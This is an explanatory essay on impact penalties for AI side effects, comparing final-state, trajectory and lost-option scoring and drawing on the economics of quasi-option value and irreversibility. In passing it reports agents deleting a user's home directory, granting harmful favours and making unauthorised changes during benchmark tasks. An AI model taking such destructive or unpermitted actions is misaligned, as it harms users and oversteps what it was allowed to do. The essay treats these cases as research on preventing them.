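# Should Penalties for AI Side Effects Price Irreversibility or Only the Final Change?

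## What a side-effect penalty is and what it can measure

In AI safety research, a side effect is a change that an agent causes but its task did not require. An impact penalty is an amount the designer subtracts from the agent's reward for disturbing its surroundings, in the hope that the agent will do its job and leave everything else roughly alone. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Researchers published the best-known proposals between 2015 and 2020 and tested them mostly in very small simulated worlds. The proposals differ on what the penalty should measure.

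The standard example, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), is a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over, because going around it takes longer and keeping it intact earns no reward. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short an electrical socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every such thing in advance. The paper also gives a reason to expect unplanned changes to be bad on average, which is that the room may already reflect what people want, so a disturbance is more likely to spoil it than improve it. Both points support a general penalty on "change to the environment". Software agents can cause side effects too. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI described a coding model that accidentally deleted the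 user's home directory while trying to set up a temporary one (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026).

A rule that forbids an agent from doing anything it cannot undo can make its task impossible. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) shows this with a second example, in which an agent has to make an omelette. Breaking an egg is as irreversible as breaking the vase, but the omelette requires it, whereas the agent can reach the far side of the room without touching the vase. Requiring that the starting state always remain reachable therefore prevents the agent from making the omelette, however large the reward.

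Weakening the ban to a bonus for being able to return to the starting state doesn't help much. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) points out that the agent loses this bonus once it breaks the first egg, because it can no longer return to that state. It then loses nothing more by setting the kitchen on fire. The designer needs a penalty that grows with the size of the disturbance and that a valuable enough task can outweigh.

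### The penalty formula

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced a set of test worlds, laid out as small grids, that illustrate the basic terms. A *state* is a full description of the world at one moment, here the positions of the agent and every object. An *action* is a move, here one square left, right, up or down. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The *reward* is the number the agent receives after each step, in these worlds 50 for entering the goal square and −1 for every step taken. A *discount factor*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

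In one of these worlds, a box blocks the way to the goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays permanently. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right and can push it back afterwards. The reward is higher for the short route. Leike and colleagues also kept a second score, hidden from the agent, that deducts 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for a box against a wall. An impact penalty is meant to make the agent behave as if it could see the second score, without anyone telling it about boxes.

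Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, gave a general form that covers most of the proposals. In slightly simplified notation:

$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda \cdot d(s_t, b_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at time $t$ and $R_{\text{spec}}$ is the task reward that the designer wrote down. The *baseline* $b_t$ is the state to which we compare the agent's result. The *deviation measure* $d$ is the rule that turns the difference between the two into a number. The *penalty weight* λ (some papers write β or μ) sets how much that number counts against the task reward.

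With a suitable penalty weight λ, one formula can lead the agent to spare the vase and still make the omelette. Suppose the agent loses 2 points of reward by going round the vase and gains 50 by making the omelette, and that a broken vase and a broken egg each count as a deviation of 0.1, penalised once. The agent goes round the vase if 0.1λ is more than 2 and makes the omelette if 0.1λ is less than 50, so any λ between 20 and 500 works. If the omelette were worth only 1 point, λ would have to be below 10 for the agent to make it, and no single weight would give the right behaviour in both cases.

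The agent's behavior therefore depends heavily on λ, and a good value is harder to find than the formula suggests. In their 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values, from 0.1 to 300, separately for each penalty in each world, and kept whichever did best on the hidden score. A designer outside the laboratory has no hidden score, but could start with a large λ and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the agent can then go straight from doing nothing to doing damage. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) suggests reading λ, loosely, as the designer's degree of doubt about whether the stated reward is right.

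The same trade-off appears with language models. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers working on language-model agents have mostly looked for side effects during evaluation. But *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), which studies agents that do each other favours at the expense of an absent team, added an explicit penalty on harmful favours. Among the favours designed as traps, the rate of harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5% instead of 77.5%, so some of the reduction in harm came from helping less.

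Three baselines are in common use:

- **Starting state**: the world as it was when the agent began.
- **Inaction**: the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing from the beginning.
- **Stepwise inaction**: the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing in place of its latest action.

Each baseline can reward odd behaviour, such as putting a rescued vase back in danger to return to that baseline. The deviation measure is a separate choice, and it determines what kind of harm the agent is penalised for.

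### What to charge for

*Final-state scoring* penalises an agent only for how the world differs from the baseline when the agent has finished. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) supplied much of the thinking behind it. The paper proposes describing the world by millions or billions of assorted variables, such as air pressure in Dhaka or closing numbers on the Shanghai stock exchange. An AI is then penalised for making their likely values differ from those in a world where nobody had switched it on. One variant estimates how much of a slice of the future, perhaps fifty years ahead, an observer would need to examine to tell whether the AI had ever run. This variant does not penalise effects that have disappeared by then.

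*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) turned a measure of this type into a working benchmark. Its world runs on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which cells live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. When the agent has finished, the program runs the board for another 1,000 steps and does the same with a copy that the agent never touched. It then calculates how far the living cells would have to move to turn the average picture of one board into that of the other. A random pattern that regrows after the agent tramples it adds very little to this distance. Some of the test levels put such patterns next to fragile ones that never recover, to test whether an agent will spare the fragile ones and trample only those that regrow.

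*Trajectory scoring* penalizes harm at every step, including harm that is over by the end. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) argues for it using the example of agents that telephone banks and customers. An agent that calls someone repeatedly or outside business hours can settle a billing dispute just as well as one that doesn't. The method keeps the reward for the outcome and adds a program that checks each action against fixed rules and subtracts λ for each violation. On TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, a small model trained this way committed 0.66 violations per episode, compared with 3.71 for the same model trained on outcomes alone. Both models solved only about a tenth of the tasks, so the result is better evidence of restraint than of competence. In a separate test, training on the penalty with no outcome reward reduced success to zero on every run, because doing nothing is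 the easiest way to avoid violations.

However, someone had to write those rules, so they are a list of penalties for specific harms. Amodei and colleagues wanted a general penalty because such lists are never complete. A general way to score trajectories would need a deviation measure that detects temporary harm without anyone having named that harm beforehand.

*Lost-option scoring* penalizes an agent when states or goals become impossible or harder for it to reach. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Victoria Krakovna explained that *relative reachability* compares the options the agent has after a course of action with those it would have had if it had done nothing. Reachability is how surely and quickly the agent can get from one state to another, and relative reachability is the average loss of it over all states, compared with the do-nothing baseline. Breaking a hundred vases puts more states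 out of reach than breaking one, so the penalty grows with the damage. *Attainable utility*, from Turner and colleagues, uses goals instead of states. It is the most the agent could still achieve for a given goal from its current state. A broken vase lowers that figure for every goal that involves the vase. Krakovna and colleagues wrote in their 2020 paper that side effects matter because people may want the agent to do other things later in the same environment.

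### When the agent pays and what it pays for

Relative reachability penalizes the agent at every time step, but it doesn't score the trajectory. Each penalty depends only on the options open from the present state and those open from the baseline, so past events matter only if they still affect the present state. Suppose a robot frightens a child at step 5 and the child has calmed down by step 6. The robot receives no penalty for the fright at step 6, and it receives one at step 5 only if the fright made something unreachable or slower to reach.

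The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues clearly separates when a side-effect measure is applied from what it measures. It replaces the penalty with a bonus for being able to complete possible future tasks. The agent receives the full bonus when it reaches the end of its current task and a fraction 1 − γ of it at each earlier step (one hundredth if γ is 0.99). Although the bonus is weighted heavily towards the end, the version that compares the agent with a do-nothing baseline produces the same incentives as relative reachability in a deterministic world, where each action has exactly one possible result.

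SafeLife allows both schedules too. According to *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020), the suite computes an overall side-effect score after the episode and can also issue a penalty at each step during training. Conversely, a designer could score the trajectory but apply the penalty only at the end, for example by counting an agent's rude telephone calls as they happen and subtracting the total when the work is done.

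The timing of the penalty still matters. An agent learns more easily which action to avoid if the penalty arrives with that action, which is why Li and Shi attach it there. A penalty applied at every step also accumulates. If $d$ counts the objects that are out of place, a door left open for ten steps is penalized ten times as much as a door left open for one, even though $d$ only compares two states. Penalizing each step can therefore make a measure of states behave a little like trajectory scoring, but it can't account for a harm that the measure leaves out.

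### Harm that passes and damage that someone repairs

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives two everyday cases on which the three views differ. In the first, a self-driving car goes through a puddle without slowing down and soaks people on the pavement, who then dry off. This is *transient harm*, which ends and leaves no lasting change in the state being measured. In the second, a robot leaves marks on a wall and somebody has to repaint it. This is *restorable damage*, which someone can undo using time or resources. The vase belongs to neither group, because the robot can't restore it, however skilled it is.

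Final-state scoring doesn't penalize the splash. It penalizes the marked wall in full if the designer takes the measurement before the painter arrives, and not at all if the painter gets there first. Trajectory scoring penalizes the car for the splash and the robot for every day that people lived with the marks. Lost-option scoring gives the splash almost no penalty, since pedestrians can do everything they could before once they are dry. It penalizes the marked wall slightly if reachability is discounted for delay, because it will now take some time to get a clean wall, and not at all if there is no discount.

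That last answer depends on whether the robot can paint, because Krakovna and colleagues define reachability by the best that the agent itself could do. If the robot cannot hold a brush and its model of the world contains no painter, the clean wall is as unreachable as the unbroken vase.

What the designer includes in the state also affects whether a harm counts as transient or a repair as complete. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, classify the actions of software agents by how far anyone can reverse them, and they count a restoration as exact only if no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. An agent can delete a public message, but anyone who has read it still knows its contents. In one of their database tests, undoing the agent's work meant dropping a table that the agent had created. This made the database look exactly as it had before the agent started,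 but it also deleted a row that someone else had added in the meantime. They also note that an action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it, even if the compensation is adequate.

A designer who chooses a deviation measure therefore decides whether to penalize the soaked pedestrians and the repainted wall at all, and how much more to penalize the broken vase than either. The penalty could depend on the final state of the world, on everything that happened along the way, or on what has become impossible. If the penalty already counts the broken vase as damage, the designer must also decide whether to increase it because nobody can mend the vase.

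## Why economists add a charge for irreversible decisions

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave a reason to add a charge when development destroys wild land permanently. A cost-benefit analysis of a dam or a new farm already counts the lost forest as a cost, but their paper, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that ordinary analysis still favours irreversible development too much when better information about the forest will arrive later. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

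The error arises because analysts usually replace each uncertain benefit with its average and then choose the plan with the highest total. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, concedes that this "may seem irrational" but adds that generations of analysts, including Fisher, have done it. The shortcut does no harm if the planner has to fix the whole plan today. But the planner can decide again in ten years, when botanists know more about the forest, as long as it hasn't been cleared.

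### A piece of wild land

Suppose a planner must decide twice, now and later, what to do with a piece of wild land. If the planner develops it now, it yields 1 today and 6 later, and nobody can make it wild again. If the planner leaves it wild, it yields nothing today. Later, the wild land will prove to be worth either 10, perhaps because a plant there turns out to be useful, or 0, with equal chances. The planner can also leave it wild today and develop it later, which yields 6.

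In the first case, the planner will learn nothing before the later decision. Developing now is the best option, worth 1 + 6 = 7. Leaving the land wild today and developing it later is worth 6, and leaving it wild for good is worth 5 on average.

Now suppose that, just before the later decision, the planner learns what the wild land is worth. If it is worth 10, the planner keeps it. If it is worth 0, the planner develops it and gets 6. The average of 10 and 6 is 8, so preserving the land today is now better than developing it today, 8 to 7. The benefits and odds are the same as before, but learning before choosing raises the value of preserving the land from 6 to 8. This gain of 2 is the *quasi-option value*. It does not depend on a dislike of risk, because the planner only compares averages.

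With the same numbers, if the planner could turn developed land back into wild land for free, developing now would be worth 9, which is 1 today plus 8 later by the same reasoning as before. Because the planner can't turn it back, developing now is worth only 7, so irreversibility lowers its value by 2.

Irreversibility doesn't justify a charge by itself. If everyone knew that the wild land would be worth exactly 5, the planner would learn nothing by waiting, and the quasi-option value would be zero. It would also be zero if the land might be worth 5.5 or 4.5, because the planner would develop it later in either case. If the land might be worth 7 or 3, the quasi-option value would be 0.5. Waiting has this value only if the planner could learn something that would change the decision, and the value is higher when the possible outcomes are further apart. Similarly, if the owner of a vase knows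 exactly what it is worth, now and in the future, an ordinary penalty for breaking it already covers the loss.

### The two-period model

*Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) sets out the general argument in Michael Hanemann's notation. Let $d_1$ be the share of the land that the planner develops in the first period and $d_2$ the share developed in the second. Development is irreversible, so neither can be negative, and together they cannot exceed 1. The first-period benefit is $B_1(d_1)$, which the planner knows. The second-period benefit is $B_2(d_1 + d_2, \theta)$, where θ stands for whatever the planner does not yet know. Both include any benefits from land that is still wild. The model also assumes that benefits are proportional to the area developed, so the best choice is always to develop everything or nothing.

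An asterisk marks the values for a planner who will learn nothing, and a hat marks those for a planner who will learn θ before the second period. $E$ stands for the average over all possible values of θ. Preserving the land in the first period is worth

$$V^*(0) = B_1(0) + \max\{E[B_2(0,\theta)],\ E[B_2(1,\theta)]\}$$

without learning, and

$$\hat{V}(0) = B_1(0) + E[\max\{B_2(0,\theta),\ B_2(1,\theta)\}]$$

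with it. The two formulas differ only in the order of the steps. Without learning, the planner averages and then chooses the better option. With learning, the planner chooses the better option for each value of θ, and the average comes afterwards. Developing the land in the first period is worth the same to both planners, because it leaves nothing to decide:

$$V^*(1) = \hat{V}(1) = B_1(1) + E[B_2(1,\theta)]$$

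Choosing after the news can't be worse on average than choosing before it. For any particular θ, the larger of two benefits is at least as large as either one, so its average is at least as large as either average. Mathematicians would say that the maximum is a convex function, meaning that its graph never bends downwards, and apply Jensen's inequality: the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function of the average. In the land example, the later decision is worth 6 for as long as the wild land is worth less than 6, and above that it is worth whatever the wild land is worth. A graph of this is flat and then rises. A straight line from its height at 0 (which is 6) to its height at 10 (which is 10) passes through 8 at the midpoint, where the graph itself is still at 6. The gap of 2 is the quasi-option value:

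$$OV = \hat{V}(0) - V^*(0) \geq 0$$

Learning does not change the value of developing and cannot lower the value of preserving. It can therefore turn a decision to develop into a decision to preserve, but never the reverse. Economists call this the *irreversibility effect*.

The argument depends on the assumption that the news will arrive whether or not the planner develops the land. Fisher and Hanemann think this is reasonable for a wild species, whose value people discover by studying it. The assumption would fail where the planner could learn only by developing, as when an oil company drills a test well.

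### A charge that development can outweigh

An earlier note, *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985), describes the quasi-option value as a "shadow tax on development". Suppose the planner still ignores the news and values preservation at 6. A tax of 2 lowers the value of developing from 7 to 5, so preserving is better by 1. A planner who does the calculation properly gets the same margin, with preserving worth 8 and developing worth 7.

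This tax still allows development that is valuable enough. If the developed land yielded 3 today instead of 1, developing now would be worth 9 against 8 for preserving, so the planner should develop. With the tax, the comparison is 7 against 6, which leads to the same decision. Arrow and Fisher made this point in 1974, in a passage that Fisher and Hanemann quote, writing that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, "which are then balanced against costs in the usual way". The charge resembles an impact penalty with a finite weight, which lets the agent cause side effects when the result is valuable enough.

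A. Myrick Freeman objected that quasi-option value could be negative. Fisher and Hanemann reply that Freeman confused it with the net benefit of preserving the land. When developed land yields 3 today, that net benefit is 8 − 9 = −1, while the quasi-option value is still 2. News about the land would still be useful to someone who had kept it, even though keeping it was the wrong choice.

### Two option values that economists confused

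Financial economists reached a similar idea. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck compared a firm's chance to build a factory with a call option, which gives its holder the right but not the duty to buy a share at a fixed price. In the simplest version, the price of the factory's product will either rise or fall next year and then stay there. A firm that waits a year loses a year's sales, but it avoids building a factory it would regret if the price fell. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is what the firm gains from being able to invest now or later instead of now or never.

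Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, separates this from quasi-option value by comparing planners with different amounts of foresight. In the land example, all of them value developing now at 7. A planner who thinks the choice is now or never values preservation at 5. One who sees that development could wait, but expects no news, values preservation at 6, and one who expects the news values it at 8.

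| Quantity | In the land example | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Net present value | 7 − 5 = 2 | The gain from developing now instead of never |
| Simple option value | 6 − 5 = 1 | The gain from being able to develop later, without any news, once the planner has kept the land |
| Quasi-option value | 8 − 6 = 2 | The gain from the news, once the planner has kept the land |
| Dixit-Pindyck option value | 8 − 7 = 1 | The gain from being able to wait and learn, compared with the best choice between now and never |

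The two option values lead to the same decision through different rules. Dixit and Pindyck's option value already has the value of the best alternative subtracted, so the planner waits whenever it is above zero, as it is here. When it is zero, the planner develops if the net present value is positive. With quasi-option value, the planner adds the simple option value and waits if the sum is greater than the net present value. Here the sum is 2 + 1 = 3 and the net present value is 2, so the planner waits.

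Charging only the quasi-option value would leave this planner undecided, because it equals the net present value. The right charge therefore depends on what the planner has overlooked. It is 2 if the planner forgot only the news, and 3 if the planner also forgot that development could wait.

In Traeger's own example, a project costs 1 and will pay back either 4 or 0, with equal chance, so its net present value is 1. Postponing it multiplies all later values by a discount factor β. The simple option value is then β and the quasi-option value is β/2. Waiting is worth their sum, 1.5β, and is right only if that is more than 1, the value of acting now. At β = 0.9, waiting is worth 1.35, so the planner should wait, and the Dixit-Pindyck value is 0.35. At β = 0.5, waiting is worth 0.75, so the planner should act at once. The Dixit-Pindyck value is then zero, but the quasi-option value is still 0.25.

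The two are easy to confuse because they are equal in some simple cases, including a version of Traeger's project that pays 2 or 0. The names added to the confusion. Arrow and Fisher had added "quasi" to distinguish their term from an older option value, which concerned attitudes to risk and could be negative, but many later writers dropped the prefix.

Fisher then argued in the 1997 paper that the Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher values were equivalent. Fisher wrote the Dixit-Pindyck value as the difference between two maxima, one with learning and one without, and cancelled the terms that appear in both. The cancellation is valid only if preserving is the better choice both with and without learning. In the land example, developing is better without learning, so the Dixit-Pindyck value is 8 − 7 = 1, while the Arrow-Fisher quasi-option value is 8 − 6 = 2. Traeger credits Mensink and Requate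 with pointing out in 2005 that the two values differ.

The confusion has continued. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, cites Traeger on the difference, then defines quasi-option value as the value of waiting minus the value of the better immediate commitment. For the land example, that would give 1, the Dixit-Pindyck figure. Mäler (2002), in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, instead subtracts the value of preserving the land for good, which would give 3. Anyone who borrows a figure for "option value" from this literature needs to check which definition it uses.

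### The wild-corn calculation

In the 1970s, botanists found a wild grass related to corn in a remote, mountainous part of Mexico. Unlike farmed corn, it is perennial, so it does not need replanting every year. Fisher and Krutilla (1983) report in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation* that the area was due for development. They estimated that a perennial hybrid could save American farmers about 4 billion dollars a year in seed and soil preparation, a figure they called "highly conjectural".

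Fisher and Hanemann used the case in their 1989 paper to show how someone might calculate an option value. They started with a simplified version of published estimates of U.S. corn supply and demand. A new kind of corn would lower the cost of supply, and its benefit is the combined gain to consumers and producers. With existing seed, the supply curve starts at about $1.97 a bushel. They assumed that the best possible new corn would lower this to $1.25, a gain worth $6.82 billion a year.

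They also assumed that preserving the land had a 25% chance of bringing any benefit at all. For development, they assumed a 90% chance of a positive benefit and a maximum of 7 billion dollars. These assumptions give the following averages for the second period:

- **Preserving the land:** 0.763 billion dollars
- **Developing it:** 3.111 billion dollars
- **Option value:** 0.328 billion dollars

Development looks about four times as good as preservation on average. Even so, the planner should develop the land now only if today's benefits from development exceed those from preservation by more than $328 million. An analyst who ignored the chance of learning more would develop for any positive difference.

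The supply and demand curves came from data, but the figures that produce the uncertainty were hypothetical: the 25% and 90% chances, the price of 1.25 dollars and the maximum of 7 billion. Fisher and Hanemann also admit to "cheating", since botanists had already found the plant, and suggest reading the result as the option value in the year before the discovery. Part of the option value is unrelated to corn, because even with no chance of a useful plant, the other assumptions would give about 0.04 billion dollars from letting the planner wait and avoid development that turned out to lose money. The calculation shows how an option value can matter when the averages strongly favour development, but 0.328 billion is not an estimate of the hillside's value.

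Empirical estimates of option value are scarce and vary a lot. The OECD chapter describes a study of forests in Costa Rica by Bulte and colleagues (2002), who found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but that option value mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as what the forest is worth to people in other countries. The chapter also describes a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa. The compensation they implicitly required for committing at once, instead of taking another year to learn more, was over 75% of what they would pay on average for the improvement.

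In the Clear Lake survey, the commitment was to a clean-up, so the reason for waiting counted against improving the environment. The OECD makes a similar point about climate policy. Money spent on reducing emissions may be impossible to recover, which is a reason to wait, but warming during the wait may be impossible to reverse. A planner who adds a charge only for acting ignores the irreversible harm that waiting can cause.

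### When the irreversibility effect fails

Arrow, Fisher and Henry's result is simplest when the choice is all or nothing, but many real choices are partial, such as clearing a third of a forest. Hanemann notes in *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) that some of the conclusions need modifying when the planner can choose any level of development. Mäler proves that the effect still holds if the total benefit is the sum of the two periods' benefits and each extra piece of development brings no more benefit than the one before. Under those conditions, a planner who expects more information should develop less land now than one who doesn't, or at least no more.

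Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that the irreversibility effect can fail more generally. His theorem concerns how much one more unit of today's action changes the value of the later decision, given what the planner will believe by then. If this change is a concave function of those beliefs, meaning that its graph never bends upwards, better information calls for less of the action today. If it is convex, better information calls for more, and an irreversible action can fall into either case.

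Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) explain Epstein's saving example in detail in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*. A person divides wealth between spending and saving over three periods. Savings earn a known return at first and an uncertain return afterwards, and the person learns something about the uncertain return before the second decision. Spending is irreversible because the person can't save money already spent. By analogy with the forest, the prospect of learning about the return should make the person save more at first.

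The prospect of better information leads a person to hold money back, in case the return turns out to be high, only if they are fairly willing to move spending from one period to another. Someone who wants to spend about the same amount in every period expects the news to help them use the remaining money better, so later periods already look more comfortable. They even things out by spending more today, which is the more irreversible choice.

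Economists disagree about how much this matters. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied a product that may turn out to be harmful. They found that expected scientific progress justifies cutting consumption early only if people's *prudence* (how strongly uncertainty makes them save) is more than twice their *absolute risk aversion* (how much they dislike a gamble). For the utility functions in Epstein's example, this condition holds only when relative risk aversion is below 1. Gollier and colleagues call their conditions "quite restrictive but plausible".

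Narain and colleagues reply that such conditions are sufficient for the effect but not necessary. They regard the saving example as a special case, because in the usual model of an investment the benefits from different periods add up. They also ran simulations that varied attitudes to risk separately from willingness to shift spending over time. The effect failed only when people were unwilling to shift spending, whatever their attitude to risk. These arguments defend the effect well for ordinary investments, but they don't restore a general rule that better information always favours the more reversible choice. Mäler also finds cases where the effect reverses because the planner can repair the damage at a cost.

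### A correction for a faulty calculation

Quasi-option value is the size of the error a planner makes by using averages and ignoring what later information will make possible. In their 1985 note, Fisher and Hanemann reject treating it as another benefit of the forest, like its timber or birds. They agree with Freeman that nobody can estimate it separately and then put it into the analysis, because it comes out of an analysis that someone has already done properly. What people would pay just to know that a species exists, by contrast, is a separate benefit.

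A planner who has already taken the news into account should therefore not add the charge. If developed land again yields 3 today, a planner who expects the news values developing at 9 and preserving at 8, and rightly develops. If the planner also deducts the quasi-option value of 2, developing falls to 7 and the planner wrongly preserves the land. A textbook by Freeman and colleagues, quoted in the OECD chapter, likewise states that a decision maker who already knows the best strategy for using later information has no reason to calculate quasi-option value.

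Whether an impact penalty should charge extra for irreversible changes therefore depends partly on how the agent plans. If the agent compares plans by their average outcomes and ignores what people may learn later, the charge can correct that mistake. But it will make an agent that already accounts for later learning too cautious.

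## The case for scoring the final state

Final-state scoring judges an agent by how it leaves things, with no separate penalty for irreversibility. People judge a plumber in roughly the same way. If everything in the kitchen is in its place afterwards, they don't ask whether a chair was moved during the job.

Scoring the final state is practical because someone can inspect it without having watched the agent work. An agent also gets credit for tidying up. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, after which the wind could knock over a vase indoors. If the designer compares the outcome with what would have happened had the agent done nothing, the agent can protect the vase and avoid the penalty by closing the door.

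Scoring the final state also doesn't require a model of everything the agent might do later. Relative reachability depends on how quickly the agent could get from its present state to every other state, whereas a distance measure compares only the final state and a baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, the designer can record it. A do-nothing baseline requires the designer to predict what would have happened without the agent's actions, but that is only one alternative history.

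### The world without the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein developed this idea for an AI far more powerful than a household robot. The AI maximises $u - \mu R$, where $u$ is its task score and $\mu R$ is the weighted impact penalty. They put an upper limit on $u$ but none on $R$, so no task success can outweigh a large enough disturbance.

The baseline is the world in which the AI never starts. In the thought experiment that defines it, the start signal passes along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. $X$ means the signal arrives, and $\neg X$ means it doesn't. The AI estimates how the world would turn out in each case.

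Two worlds would always differ if compared atom by atom, so they count as the same if they match on all the coarse features the designer has listed. If $V_w$ is the list of feature values in world $w$, one version of the penalty is

$$R = \max_w |P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)|$$

$R$ is the largest change that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any one combination of feature values. Suppose the only feature is whether a stock index closes up or down. If switching on the AI raises the chance of "up" from 50% to 53%, $R$ is 0.03.

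Armstrong and Levinstein hope that an AI could not gain much power without disturbing some of the features, which need not matter in themselves. They concede that an AI already in control of the world could set every feature to any value, so the penalty has to stop the AI before it gains that control.

With many features, this formula can miss a large change, because every exact combination of values is very unlikely. An AI could shift the future from one set of a million equally likely combinations to a completely different million, and no single probability would change by more than one in a million. Adding up the changes would reveal the shift. Armstrong and Levinstein do allow for "softer" versions of the maximum, and they also suggest checking whether turning on the AI makes much difference to any of a large set of possible goals.

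A harder problem is that the penalty also covers the good the AI is supposed to do. News of a single useful action could spread and affect economic policy or later AI research, so there may be no value of μ at which the AI does something useful but nothing dangerous. One solution is to exempt the intended effect. If the AI's job is to send a message, the penalty compares only worlds in which the same message went out, whether the AI or a random generator wrote it. This discourages the AI from influencing the world in other ways, but doesn't make the message itself safe.

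### What the starting state reveals

One reason Amodei and colleagues gave for penalising change is that a room may already be arranged as people want it. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues used the same idea to infer which changes people would mind. Suppose Alice has been walking about a room for some time before a robot arrives, and a vase in the middle is still intact. Someone who didn't care about the vase would probably have broken it by now, so the robot can infer that Alice does care.

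Their algorithm describes Alice's preferences by a set of weights θ on features such as the number of broken vases. It assumes that she usually, but not always, chooses actions that serve those preferences. For each θ, it calculates how likely the robot's starting state $s_0$ would be, adding up every history that could have produced it:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{histories ending in } s_0} p(\text{history} \mid \theta)$$

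It then looks for the weights that best explain the starting state, and the robot combines them with its task reward. Shah and colleagues compared this method with relative reachability and with a simple penalty on the distance from the starting features. They used five small test worlds:

| Desired behaviour | Distance penalty | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go round a vase | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
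| Leave a moving toy train intact | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Harvest apples without being told to | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Keep a train supplied with batteries without being told to | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Spare a vase that Alice never went near | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

With the distance penalty, the robot broke the toy train immediately, because a broken train stays where it was at the start. The choice of baseline caused this failure, since the train would also have moved if the robot had done nothing. In the battery world, one of two batteries was gone and the train was still running, so the algorithm inferred that Alice was willing to use batteries to keep it going. The other two methods penalised the robot for using a battery.

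The algorithm failed in the last world because Alice's route never went near the vase, so its survival wasn't evidence of her wishes. When the algorithm wasn't given Alice's starting point, it accounted for other routes, and the robot spared the vase. Shah and colleagues also point out that people want oxygen in the atmosphere, but human effort didn't put it there, so the algorithm wouldn't infer that preference.

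The original method needs hand-written features and complete knowledge of how the world works. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced both with learned features and a learned model for simulating human actions backwards. From a single state, the new method could reproduce a particular skill in a simulated robot. This extends the idea beyond grid worlds, although copying a skill is a different test from avoiding side effects.

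### Final-state checks on language-model agents

Many tests of language-model agents already check the final state. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), an agent helps a simulated customer of a shop or an airline, using tools that change a database. To pass, it must leave the database identical to one prepared in advance and include any required information in its replies. An agent that issues an extra refund therefore fails. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can still pass after breaking the rules, for example by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm it.

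Later versions don't all make the same comparison. Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, allow each task to use some or all of five checks:

- the database comparison from the original benchmark
- tests of particular facts about the final state
- a check that the agent gave the customer the required information
- descriptions in ordinary language of what should have happened
- a check that the expected actions took place

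Their telephone-support tasks use only tests of particular facts, such as whether the customer's service is connected. An agent could restore the service, change something else and still pass, unless one of the tests covered the other change. The newer banking tasks again compare the final database with a correct one. According to *Learning on the Job* (2026), 96 of the 97 banking tasks can be graded without a language model as judge. *τ-voice*, from Sierra, the company behind these benchmarks, also scores 278 spoken customer-service tasks against the final database.

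*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) presents a more detailed version for business software. Its program compares the final records with the correct ones in all 507 cases and lists every field that differs. This catches duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects while letting the agent take any route to the right result. For coding agents, the equivalent is to inspect the files they leave behind. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes one such test, SABER, in which every model had a harmful-action rate above 54%.

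Comparing the whole final state is a much stronger test than checking only whether the agent achieved its goal. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. Among runs that met the goal, 12.8% also included a change the user had not authorised, such as commenting on an internal ticket after answering a customer's email. The figure was 4.1% when the request was clear. Comparing all the records would reveal the comment, which a check for the email would miss. The result is therefore a better argument against goal checks than against final-state scoring, though the evaluator still needs to know which changes the user permitted.

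The checking program can also have side effects. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) examined a benchmark whose scoring function replayed the correct solution in the agent's database and never restored the agent's version. The benchmark's own software was unaffected because it didn't read the database again. But a separate program that graded the work afterwards read the correct solution instead of the agent's, so in one test an agent passed after saying goodbye without changing anything.

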